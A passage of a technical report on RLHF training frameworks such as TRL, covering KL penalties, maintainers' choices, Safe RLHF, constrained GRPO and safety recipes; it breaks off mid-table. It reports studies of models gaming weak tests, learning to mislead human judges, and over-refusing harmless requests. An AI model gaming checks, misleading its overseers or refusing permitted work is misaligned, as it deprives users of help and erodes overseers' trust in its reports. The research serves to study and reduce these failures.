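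Asynchronous training gave the opposite result. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, using answers from policies that were several updates old. Training became unstable without a penalty, but a beta of just 0.005 stabilized it, with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Since large runs increasingly use asynchronous training, some developers may bring the penalty back for stability rather than safety.

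None of these 2025 experiments measured cheating or refusals. Tülu 3 provides limited evidence about refusals. Its training on verifiable rewards included a KL penalty, and the models' average safety scores still fell slightly. The scores might have fallen further without the penalty, but the Allen Institute didn't report that comparison.

There is good reason to expect the penalty to protect refusals only weakly. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and training reduces this to 50%. If refusing or helping were a single choice, the change would be 1.6 nats. The penalty would be 0.08 points at a beta of 0.05, and 0.0016 at a beta of 0.001. A harmless change of style could easily receive a larger penalty, because the penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of what the change means.

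The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the training set. If these are all maths problems, the program never compares the two models on a dangerous request. The policy could stop refusing such requests because of changes to weights it uses for both kinds of prompt, even if the KL divergence on the maths problems stays low. Adding some dangerous requests to the training set would let the penalty act on refusals directly, though a separate score for harm would do more to preserve them.

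A KL penalty discourages any change that shows up in the training answers, such as unreadable reasoning or new rudeness, even if no one thought to test for it. A checker evaluates only the final answer, and a harm score measures only harm. The penalty is therefore worth keeping for learned rewards, which the policy can exploit. For checked answers, dropping a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 removes very little restraint.

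To find out how much, researchers could train one model on coding tasks with weak tests, at betas of 0, 0.001 and 0.05, with several seeds for each and $k_1$ in the reward. They would then count cheating and refusals at points where the runs had reached the same reward. Comparing the runs after the same number of steps would make the penalty look more effective than it is, because a penalised policy learns everything more slowly, including cheating.

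The change of default also removed the only measure every user had of how far the model had moved, and this is the bigger loss. Hugging Face's documentation says that TRL records the KL divergence only if beta isn't zero. A researcher can still calculate it from saved versions of the model, but only after the run is over. Setting beta to a tiny value, such as 0.000001, restores the measurement with almost no effect on training, but it requires loading the reference model again.

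## How do maintainers decide what to keep, demote or drop?

Hugging Face turned off the KL penalty in TRL's GRPO code after several research groups stopped using it. Maintainers of training frameworks make many such decisions about which methods to support, which settings to turn on and which old code to stop repairing. TRL is the best place to follow these decisions because it goes back to 2020 and Hugging Face has published its rules for making them.

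### How PPO lost its place in TRL

TRL began as research code for PPO. In early documentation, Hugging Face described the PPO trainer as "heavily inspired" by OpenAI's summarization code. The policy and the reference model could share layers to save memory, as in trlX's Hydra. The user's script generated the answers, scored them and passed everything to the trainer for one update, so a researcher could stop between updates and read what the policy had written.

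In the second half of 2024, Hugging Face deprecated this trainer in version 0.11 of TRL because it wanted all of the library's trainers to have a consistent interface. In version 0.12, it deleted the trainer and gave its name to the replacement, which takes a reward model from the user and runs the whole training loop itself. Because the trainer with that name now works differently, anyone repeating an experiment from before the change has to install an older version of TRL or rewrite the script.

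Version 0.24 added a folder for experimental code in autumn 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.26 then moved nine trainers into it: PPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO, GKD and PRM. Nash-MD, XPO and GKD had been the main new features of version 0.11, released little more than a year earlier.

The move changes what users can expect. Stable code follows semantic versioning, so a change that breaks users' programs has to wait for a new major version, such as 2.0. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental* page, the maintainers may change or delete anything in the experimental folder in any release, without warning, and may leave bugs unfixed. To become stable, a method needs tests, a short guide, a settled interface and clear interest from users.

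When version 1.0 came out on 31 March 2026, the stable trainers were those for imitation (SFT), DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO. By late August, Hugging Face had added two more to the stable set: KTO and a new trainer for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. KTO had spent about eight months in the experimental folder, so a demotion isn't always permanent.

| Type of training | Stable in late August 2026 | Experimental |
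|---|---|---|
| On new answers from the policy | GRPO, RLOO | PPO, online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |
| Of a reward model | Reward trainer, for whole answers | PRM, for steps of reasoning |
| On a fixed dataset | SFT, DPO, KTO | BCO, CPO, ORPO |
| On a stronger model's output | Distillation | GKD, MiniLLM |

TRL may since have dropped PPO altogether. Pan's catalogue of methods, based on TRL's code from 16 October, lists PPO in six other frameworks but not in TRL. In July, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page still listed OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 repositories as references, along with the two reconstructions by Huang and colleagues.

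TRL supports learned rewards better than it supports PPO. The reward trainer is stable, and both GRPO and RLOO accept a learned reward model. A researcher who wants something close to OpenAI's original recipe on maintained code can train a reward model and use it with RLOO, which applies a KL penalty by default and lacks only the original's critic.

### Few shared parts, many copies

TRL's maintainers mostly repeat code in each trainer, where programmers would usually write it once and share it. DPO and KTO both learn from fixed datasets, but each has its own complete trainer. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers are the same almost line for line. Hugging Face explains that new methods keep overturning assumptions about what all trainers have in common, as DPO did by removing the need for a separate reward model.

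Hugging Face gives TRL's "judges" as an example of what happens when it breaks this rule. The judges shared one structure, meant for anything that evaluates a model's answers. In version 0.12, users of online DPO could supply a judge in place of a reward model. One judge, PairRM, gives the probability that the first of two answers is better. But hardly anyone used the shared structure, because it didn't match how people evaluated their models. Hugging Face now thinks it should have released the individual judges without it.

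In version 0.26, the maintainers also moved the judges to the experimental folder, along with a tool that uses a judge to compare the policy's answers with a reference model's during training. This kind of check could have caught OpenAI's reversed sign, but the maintainers no longer promise to fix the tool if it breaks.

Copying code between trainers makes it easier to check, because a reader can see most of an algorithm in one file. But if several trainers repeat a mistake, the maintainers have to find and fix every copy. Copies also diverge over time. qgallouedec (2025), in *Clean up model preparation*, found that much of TRL's code for preparing models was outdated, unnecessary or wrong, and that it varied between trainers. He warned of "maintenance headaches" and set out to make the stable trainers alike. Hugging Face advises keeping the differences between copies as small as possible,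 which takes constant attention.

Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method by weighing how many people use it against how much work it is to maintain. A method can therefore become stable because it is popular or because the maintainers find an easy way to support it. This is sensible for a library with a limited number of maintainers, but it disadvantages tools that few people need. A check for harmful answers might matter a great deal to twenty safety researchers and still be given lower priority than a slightly faster loss function with thousands of users.

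### How many people use TRL?

Hugging Face published a comparison of TRL with eight other libraries on the day it released TRL 1.0. The TRL team compiled it, and some of its other rows are judgments about quality, but these figures are counts.

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Last release before 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Same day |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months |
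| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | None |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day |
| OAT | 218 | 600 | 3 months |
| PRIME-RL | Not available | 1,200 | 7 weeks |
| PipelineRL | Not available | 400 | None |

Downloads and GitHub stars rank the libraries very differently. TRL had about 30 times as many downloads as verl but fewer stars. Automated tests can download a package every time they run, and the download figures leave out people who copy the code directly from GitHub. Downloads are also a poor guide to maintenance, since torchtune had more downloads than verl although its last release was 11 months old. Pan counted stars again on 19 October and found verl (23,926), TRL (19,551) and OpenRLHF (10,097) in the same order as before.

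TRL is used more widely than you would conclude from its own numbers. Hugging Face left Unsloth and Axolotl out of the comparison table because they are built on TRL. The table includes LLaMA-Factory, even though it also uses TRL for PPO and preference training.

The developers of the largest open models seem to use other software. Of the 13 technical reports that Pan read, four named one of the seven frameworks in the study: slime once, NeMo RL once and AReaL twice. None named TRL or verl. The training code in a TRL safety experiment may therefore be quite different from the code used to train the models its results are meant to apply to.

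### Warnings that would interrupt a bad run

In the announcement of TRL 1.0, Hugging Face complained that people judge training runs by watching curves and reading a few samples. It planned to have TRL detect when a policy is improving, collapsing, drifting from familiar text, no longer making progress or "over-optimizing the verifier". TRL would print a warning with a suggested fix, which a person or an AI agent could act on.

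One of Hugging Face's three examples of such warnings suggests a larger batch when the run uses only 34% of the GPU's memory. Another suggests a lower learning rate when 43% of updates have a probability ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. That ratio is always 1 at TRL's default of one update per batch, so the second warning would never appear.

The remaining example is a message shown when the standard deviation of rewards within a group falls to 0.01. It is a warning that the advantages have collapsed, which is correct if 0.01 is an average over many groups, most of which have identical rewards. But with a learned reward model, scores that barely differ still produce full-sized advantages, so the user would need a different warning.

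None of the examples deals with over-optimizing the verifier, the failure that matters most for safety and is hardest to detect. If a model's pass rate on coding tasks rises from 40% to 90%, the reward looks the same whether the model has learned to program or to trick the tests. TRL would need a second measurement to distinguish the two, such as hidden tests or human review of some answers. A warning about drift would be easier to write, but the usual way to measure drift is to compare the policy with the reference model, which TRL's GRPO code no longer loads by default.

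By late August, Hugging Face had published at least 12 more releases. The summary of new features on TRL's front page at that time covered the distillation trainer but didn't mention warnings. That isn't enough to tell whether Hugging Face has added any.

### How few methods get in

Pan's October 2026 study measures how often published methods become part of a framework. It follows verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo RL, slime, AReaL and Alibaba's ROLL, which each have their own training loop, a choice of reinforcement learning algorithms, an open development process and at least 2,000 GitHub stars. Four others qualified, but adding them would have raised the share of methods included in a framework from 2.3% to only 2.4%.

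To find the methods, Pan started with 139,135 computer science preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning. Of these, 1,598 proposed what Pan calls a general method, a new or modified part of reinforcement learning for language models of any kind. Pan labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, then checked 200 by hand and agreed with 188 of the labels.

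A method counted as included if working code for it reached the main version of a framework, even as an experiment or an example. Pan traced each framework's settings through its history and searched the code for references to the papers. Only 37 of the 1,598 methods met this standard. Seven were in three or more frameworks, and one, TRL's way of averaging the loss over tokens, was on by default.

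Frameworks are adding about as many new methods as before, although far more are being published. The number of general methods published per quarter rose from 72 in the first quarter of 2025 to 386 in the first quarter of 2026. The number added to a framework within 180 days stayed between five and seven, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

Methods that frameworks add are usually added quickly, at a median of 30 days after publication. GSPO, which limits changes to the probability of a whole answer instead of single tokens, was in TRL after three days and is now in all seven frameworks. GRPO took much longer. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, but none of the seven frameworks had it until 20 January 2025, 350 days later. The method hadn't changed, but DeepSeek had used it to train R1, the famous model it released that month.

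### What the successful methods had in common

Pan compared the 31 included methods from 2025 with 150 others from the same year, chosen at random within each quarter. The percentages leave out papers that didn't report the feature in question.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, limit, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
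| Added a training stage, a model or a system component | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Set out to fix a training failure the researchers had observed | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

Releasing code made no apparent difference. Pan still found the differences in model size and type of change after leaving out every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks, so they aren't just a result of companies adding their own work. But the comparison can't show what caused a method to succeed, because a team that can afford to train a 30-billion-parameter model probably has other advantages too, such as a well-known name.

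These patterns make many safety tools less likely to be included. A separate harm constraint needs another model to score harm, and additions of that size were about half as common among the included methods as among the rest. University groups also rarely have the computing power for a 30-billion-parameter policy. A safety method that needs only one new setting, such as a corrected KL penalty, should be easier to get included.

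### What happens to a proposal

Most methods that no framework included were never mentioned in the frameworks' public threads. Pan downloaded all 26,960 public discussions, bug reports and proposed code changes from the seven frameworks and searched them for the papers' links, identification numbers and titles. Of the 1,561 methods that no framework had included, 1,500 (96%) didn't appear in any thread. Another 21 were mentioned only in passing, and people had proposed or asked for the remaining 40 in 48 separate threads. A search by method name lowered the share that never appeared to 95%.

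| Framework | Recent methods included | Proposals for other methods | Still open | Declined or sent elsewhere | Closed for inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 30 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| TRL | 24 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| AReaL | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeMo RL | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ROLL | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slime | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenRLHF | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

TRL's maintainers declined or redirected more proposals than all the others combined, but they usually gave a reason. They cited maintenance work in nine of the ten cases and lack of demand in eight, the same trade-off Hugging Face describes in its announcement. At verl, nobody declined a proposal, but 12 of the 20 were still open and a scheduled clean-up had closed seven. An author may well find a clear refusal more useful than no decision, since it shows what would have to change.

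Of the 28 proposals that came with code, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days. Nobody who had previously approved code for the framework had replied to 13 of those. The proposals that maintainers accepted had been open for a median of 6.5 days. Reviewers criticised many of these too, mostly for their design or missing tests, and the proposers often revised the code in response.

Feature requests are a weak guide to what people need, because even the most requested method drew only eight requests across all seven frameworks in 21 months. That method, from DAPO, replaces groups of responses that all receive the same reward. Every framework except TRL has it. TRL's maintainers added an experimental substitute that reused stored groups from earlier in the run, but they later removed it.

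Removals of recent methods are otherwise rare. Frameworks made 114 additions of methods published since January 2025, and maintainers later reversed four of them, three in TRL's experimental folder. One of those three, DPPO, is still available in verl. The count excludes TRL's demotion of PPO and other older methods, so it overstates how stable the frameworks are for someone who depends on early RLHF code.

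### Where would a safety method show up?

Pan sorted the included methods by which of 13 training failures they address. These failures all concern how smoothly and efficiently training runs, and don't include reward hacking or the loss of refusals. Pan also searched 7,075 threads that users had opened since January 2025 and found 48 reports of these failures. The table shows the most commonly reported failures and some that researchers often write about.

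| Failure | What happens | Reports by users | Methods that mention it | Of those, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with no cause given | The reward drops to zero or the loss becomes invalid | 23 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Sampler and trainer disagree | They calculate different probabilities | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Length drift | Answers keep getting longer or shorter | 5 | 167 | 5 |
| Old answers | The policy has changed since it wrote them | 3 | 52 | 4 |
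| KL penalty grows | The policy moves far from the reference model | 3 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Groups without signal | All the answers get the same reward | 1 | 109 | 2 |
| Sparse reward | The policy rarely earns anything | 0 | 218 | 4 |
| Loss of diversity | The answers become too similar | 0 | 156 | 2 |
| Entropy collapse | The policy becomes too sure of each token | 0 | 87 | 4 |

We can conclude very little from the lack of reports about reward hacking. Pan found threads by searching for keywords related to the 13 failures, so the search would miss a post about a model cheating on its tests unless the post used one of those words. Pan also read a random sample of 250 of the remaining threads and found no failure reports of any kind. But with a sample of that size, up to about 1.2% of the remaining 6,427 threads, or 77 threads, could still be reports, which is more than the 48 Pan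 found.

None of the 65 methods in Pan's catalogue is described as a way to limit harm or preserve refusals, but some could still help. FAPO, which is in verl, lowers the reward for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a simple answer checker can't detect. The corrected KL gradients in NeMo RL and TRL make the KL penalty work as users expect.

GDPO, now in verl, TRL and NeMo RL, could make a separate harm score more effective. It is designed to preserve differences between rewards that can be lost when they are added together. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and one of those four is the only harmful answer. Each answer gets 1 point for being correct and 1 for being harmless. The harmful correct answer and the harmless wrong ones all total 1, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of −0.72. GDPO scales each reward within the group before adding them. Before any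 further scaling, the harmful answer gets −1.54, the harmless wrong ones −0.58 and the harmless correct ones 1.29. This pushes the policy away from the harmful answer much more strongly than from the harmless wrong ones.

Of the 48 proposals, RLCR is the closest to a safety method. It rewards a model for accurately judging how likely it is to be right. When a user asked for it in TRL, the maintainers declined, citing low demand, the work of maintaining it and overlap with existing features. The overlap is probably real, since TRL lets users write their own reward functions, and a researcher could add a score for accurate confidence without changing the library.

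Pan's count of 1,598 general methods would leave out many other safety methods, because it excludes variants of DPO, new ways of training reward models and rewards designed for a single subject. Examples include a better way to choose preference pairs, a reward model that is harder to fool and a score for dangerous medical advice. The study therefore can't show whether frameworks accept safety methods less often than others. A method's absence from the public threads also doesn't mean that anyone rejected it, because maintainers also talk in private chats and company repositories, and most methods of every kind are missing from the threads.

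Pan also points out that including a method in a framework doesn't mean people use it. All seven frameworks can include a method that hardly anyone uses, and a popular reward function may exist only in users' own scripts. Safety researchers may find it more practical to start with such scripts, because a harm score written as a reward function needs no maintainer's approval. But its author has to repair it whenever the framework changes. A researcher who wants the maintainers to take over that work should at least ask them. Of 94 recent additions that came through a public code proposal, 22 followed an earlier request in the same framework.

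## What became of code written specifically for safety?

In 2023, researchers at Peking University built a codebase called Safe RLHF, which scores harm separately from the reward and sets a limit on that score. They no longer update the code, but other researchers still use their data and have adapted Safe RLHF's central idea to GRPO.

### Separate labels and separate models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) asked people to label answers in two steps. Labellers first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Labellers who can give only one overall preference have to decide which matters more. Labellers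 agreed with each other 62% of the time when they gave a single preference, and 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a second network, the cost model, with this loss:

$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

$C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_l$ that of the less harmful one. Each $s$ is +1 if labellers marked the answer as harmful and −1 if they marked it as safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Without them, only the difference between two costs would be meaningful, as with an ordinary reward model, so a limit on the cost would make no sense. A cost model trained on the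 rankings alone correctly classified only 55% of answers as safe or unsafe. With the extra terms, the first round's cost model classified 96% correctly.

### How the weight on harm changes

PPO then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. For each answer, the program combines two advantages:

$$\frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

$A_r$ is the advantage for reward and $A_c$ is the advantage for cost. The weight on harm, $\lambda$, is a Lagrange multiplier. Each advantage needs its own critic, so the program loads six networks instead of PPO's usual four.

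The program adjusts $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, e^{\alpha\lambda(\bar{C} - \ell)}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of the cost, $\ell$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the speed. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2. The exponent is 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.083. If the policy then becomes more cautious and the average falls to −5, the exponent is 0.04 × 1.083 × (−2) = −0.087, and $\lambda$ drops to 0.993.

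To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. The score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the harmful answer scores 2.6 and the refusal 0.8. With $\lambda$ at 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal 4. The refusal scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

The formula changes $\lambda$ slowly when $\lambda$ is small. If a long safe period has lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1, a cost 2 points over the limit raises it only to 0.1008. The limit also applies to the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 are within the limit because they average −3. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer stays within a limit.

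### The Beaver models

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, and ran the whole process three times to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training data. When they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer and then suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun.

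On the team's test prompts, people judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also found Beaver-v3 more helpful. The gap between the models' Elo ratings, a scoring system used in chess, corresponds to Beaver-v3 winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

These are large gains, but the test set included a tenth of the attack prompts from each round, so it resembled the training data. Dai and colleagues also don't report how often Beaver refuses harmless requests.

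The team compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. Training with PPO on single overall preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The team spent about $70,000 on labels and $120,000 on computing equipment.

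### The repository and its successors

ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists 111 commits to the Safe RLHF repository since May 2023, with none in the year to late March 2026. It also gives 24 November 2025 as the date of the last push, which makes the project look more active than it was. Bots submitted three of that year's four proposed changes, and nobody merged any of them, so the push was probably automatic too.

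Safe RLHF's code depends on DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's Transformers. Its list of requirements sets minimum versions for some libraries but no maximum, so a new installation fetches newer versions than the developers wrote it for. In July 2026, PKU-Alignment, the team that developed it, still featured Safe RLHF among the main projects on its GitHub page.

*Align Anything* (2024) describes the team's later, more general framework. It trains models that handle text, images and sound, using methods that include imitation, DPO and PPO. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the harm constraint to models that read images. The method can also be used in ByteDance's verl, whose developers showed that five extra lines of code could add the constraint to PPO.

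### Moving the constraint to GRPO

GRPO can completely cancel an added penalty for harm. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how this happens when the reward for a dangerous prompt is 1 minus the estimated probability of harm, and the program subtracts a further $\lambda$ times that probability. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 4, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −3.5. After GRPO's usual scaling, both sets give advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. In Han's runs, $\lambda$ climbed above 3, but the models were no safer than those trained without a limit.

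If the reward also measures something other than harm, $\lambda$ doesn't cancel completely, but changing it also changes the weight on everything else. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by standardising each score within the group before applying the weights. The paper tests it on a grid game, driving and school maths, but not on harmful requests. In the maths test, the reward favoured short answers and correctness was a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right with this method, and 73.1% when the scores were combined before standardising. PPO with a similar multiplier got 89.1%, so the older approach worked at least as well at that size, although it needs a critic.

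Han applied the corrected method to harmful requests, using a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads text and images. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored the answers. The limits were 10% for harmful help and 10% for refusals of harmless requests. Averaged over three seeds, harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell from 8.9% with ordinary GRPO to 4.8% with the corrected method, while refusals of harmless test requests rose from 1.3% to 4%. Telling the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5%, but it then refused 25% of the harmless requests.

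The method also needed an accurate scorer. At first the scorer put the average probability of refusal at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, even a model that never refused would have scored above the 10% limit, so the program kept pushing the model to refuse less. Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled answers; without that step, harm fell only to 7.6%. Safe RLHF could have the same problem. If its cost model rated every answer a point too high, a limit of −3 would work like a limit of −4.

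Fixed weights also did better in Han's results than in Dai and colleagues'. In single runs with a different scorer, a fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers and an adjustable one 7.6%, a difference too small to be clear. But 2 was the highest value the adjustable weight had reached. Fixing the weight at 1.42, where the adjustable one had settled, gave 12% harmful answers. Adjusting the weight may therefore help mainly by saving developers the search for a good fixed value.

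### Using several reward models

Ensembles address a different weakness, which is that a policy can exploit a single reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trained several reward models on preferences from a much larger reward model that stood in for people, then combined their scores cautiously so that an answer needed support from more than one model.

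Suppose three reward models score a sound answer 6, 5 and 6, and a trick answer 12, 3 and 3. The trick answer scores higher on the first model alone and on the average of all three, by 6 to 5.67, but the sound answer scores higher on the minimum, by 5 to 3.

Cautious ensembles of reward models eliminated over-optimization and improved performance by up to 70% when used to pick the highest-scoring of many generated answers. With PPO, they usually did better than a single reward model, but eliminating over-optimization also required a suitable KL penalty.

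An ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter reward models takes up about 70 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that uses less memory, in which several small output layers share one network and the lowest of their scores is used. This version may be less effective, because the same paper cites evidence that ensembles work better when their members have been pretrained separately. Output layers that share a network are likely to share many of its mistakes.

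Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 14 frameworks, described earlier, found no built-in check on whether a learned reward model is reliable. But a user can write the minimum as a reward function for TRL:

```python
def cautious_score(completions, **kwargs):
    scores = [score(completions) for score in reward_models]
    return [min(group) for group in zip(*scores)]
```

Here `reward_models` is the user's own list of scoring functions. Giving TRL each model as a separate reward wouldn't help, because the trick answer would still get the higher total score.

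### Written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. A model answers a prompt that invites harm, criticises its own answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers first train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and those choices train a reward model. Girgis and colleagues point out that helpfulness and harmlessness usually end up in a single reward, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Safe RLHF was designed to prevent this.

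The open recipe for constitutional AI in Hugging Face's alignment handbook trains models with TRL. If the recipe's ageing scripts stop working, researchers can still use its principles and the resulting comparisons with any framework that trains on preferences.

### Safety training for reasoning models

OpenAI's deliberative alignment also relies on written rules. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes the method's two stages. The model first learns from examples to recall safety policies and reason about them, and is then trained by reinforcement learning with a judge model that scores safety. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B this way, and its weights are public, but the method depends on private data.

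Most open versions reproduce only the first stage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) places two datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, in this line of work. To build STAR-1, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 public sources and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through each request using the relevant policy. GPT-4o rated the results on three criteria, and the team kept only those with full marks on all three, then cut them to a balanced set of 1,000.

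Training on STAR-1 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with DeepSpeed, and takes 45 minutes on eight GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. For one such model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe answers rose from 55.7% to 94.6%, while its reasoning score fell from 56.3% to 55.2%.

In OpenAI's version, a model can learn from examples it produced itself. Open replications often use examples from a stronger teacher model, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) does. *ThinkSafe* (2026) returns to self-generated examples.

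*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these recipes with GRPO and with its own method, Beacon. The table gives percentages for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. HarmBench and WildJailbreak test how a model responds to harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
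|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain | 44.5 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 67.6 |
| GRPO | 18.8 | 12.4 | 25.6 | 63.3 |
| Beacon | 20.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 67.9 |

Plain GRPO made the model safer, but the main drawback was that the model refused a quarter of harmless requests. In an early test, all eight answers were unsafe in half of GRPO's groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, did no better than GRPO on another model, which isn't surprising because it can't create a difference between answers that all fail.

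Beacon adds an imitation loss on a safe answer to each harmful prompt, using ThinkSafe's data. It also applies an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, which keeps the model close to its old behaviour on those prompts while letting its responses to harmful ones change. Without that penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 6.6% of harmless requests instead of 1.2%. Beacon's scores for safety, usefulness and honesty come from ArmoRM, a learned reward model, so learned reward models from early RLHF are still used in safety training.

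Other recipes mainly change the reward. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives 1 point only if a checking model finds the answer both safe and suitably helpful. *InvThink* (2025) describes a safety reward that subtracts 0.3 points when the policy refuses a harmless prompt. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses rules to reward safe reasoning about text and images.

### A separate codebase or a recipe?

Of the two cases with enough history to compare, the recipe lasted longer. Hugging Face's handbook was still receiving changes in April 2026, at least a year after the last commit to Safe RLHF. But those changes may have had nothing to do with constitutional AI, and a company that maintains tools for many users has more reason to keep updating its code than a university team that has published its paper. The recipes for reasoning models are too new to be evidence either way.

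A recipe also depends on decisions by the maintainers of the library that hosts it. Anyone who had implemented Safe RLHF's method on TRL's original PPO trainer in 2023 would have had to rewrite it when Hugging Face deleted that trainer the following year. A separate codebase avoids this problem as long as people can still install the old libraries it needs.

Reward functions are easier to move between frameworks, and companies use them for safety-related work. When Liu and colleagues trained Meta's moderation models with GRPO, rewarding only the correct label shrank the models' explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. They added a reward for reasoning quality, which didn't require a new framework.

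But the framework can still change the score that a reward function returns. If a TRL user subtracts $\lambda$ times the harm score in a reward function, GRPO's default scaling can cancel or distort $\lambda$, as Han and Girgis and colleagues found. The user also has to turn off the scaling or standardise each score separately, and check that $\lambda$ changes the policy.

The Peking University team's data has spread more widely than its code. A dataset needs far less upkeep than a program. Wang and colleagues took some of STAR-1's harmful requests from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset whose labelling method Safe RLHF follows, and OpenRLHF's example for training a reward model appears to include the team's safety data. Neither use includes Safe RLHF's separate limit on harm.

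## Do safety researchers train on these frameworks, and what did they find?

Safety researchers have trained models with trlX, TRL and verl, and much of the work since late 2025 has been about reward hacking in coding tasks. Small open models can learn to cheat on badly protected tests within about a hundred training steps. Researchers outside Anthropic have had much less success reproducing its finding that models that learn to cheat in training can later misbehave in unrelated ways.

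### Training a model to convince people

Two studies from the PPO period used trlX. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to search for prompts that make a model misbehave (red teaming). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used trlX's PPO code to test whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people.

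They trained two models with 7 billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people who checked programs in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each.

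Then 35 people judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of the models' work, including far more of the mistakes.

| What the reward was based on | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
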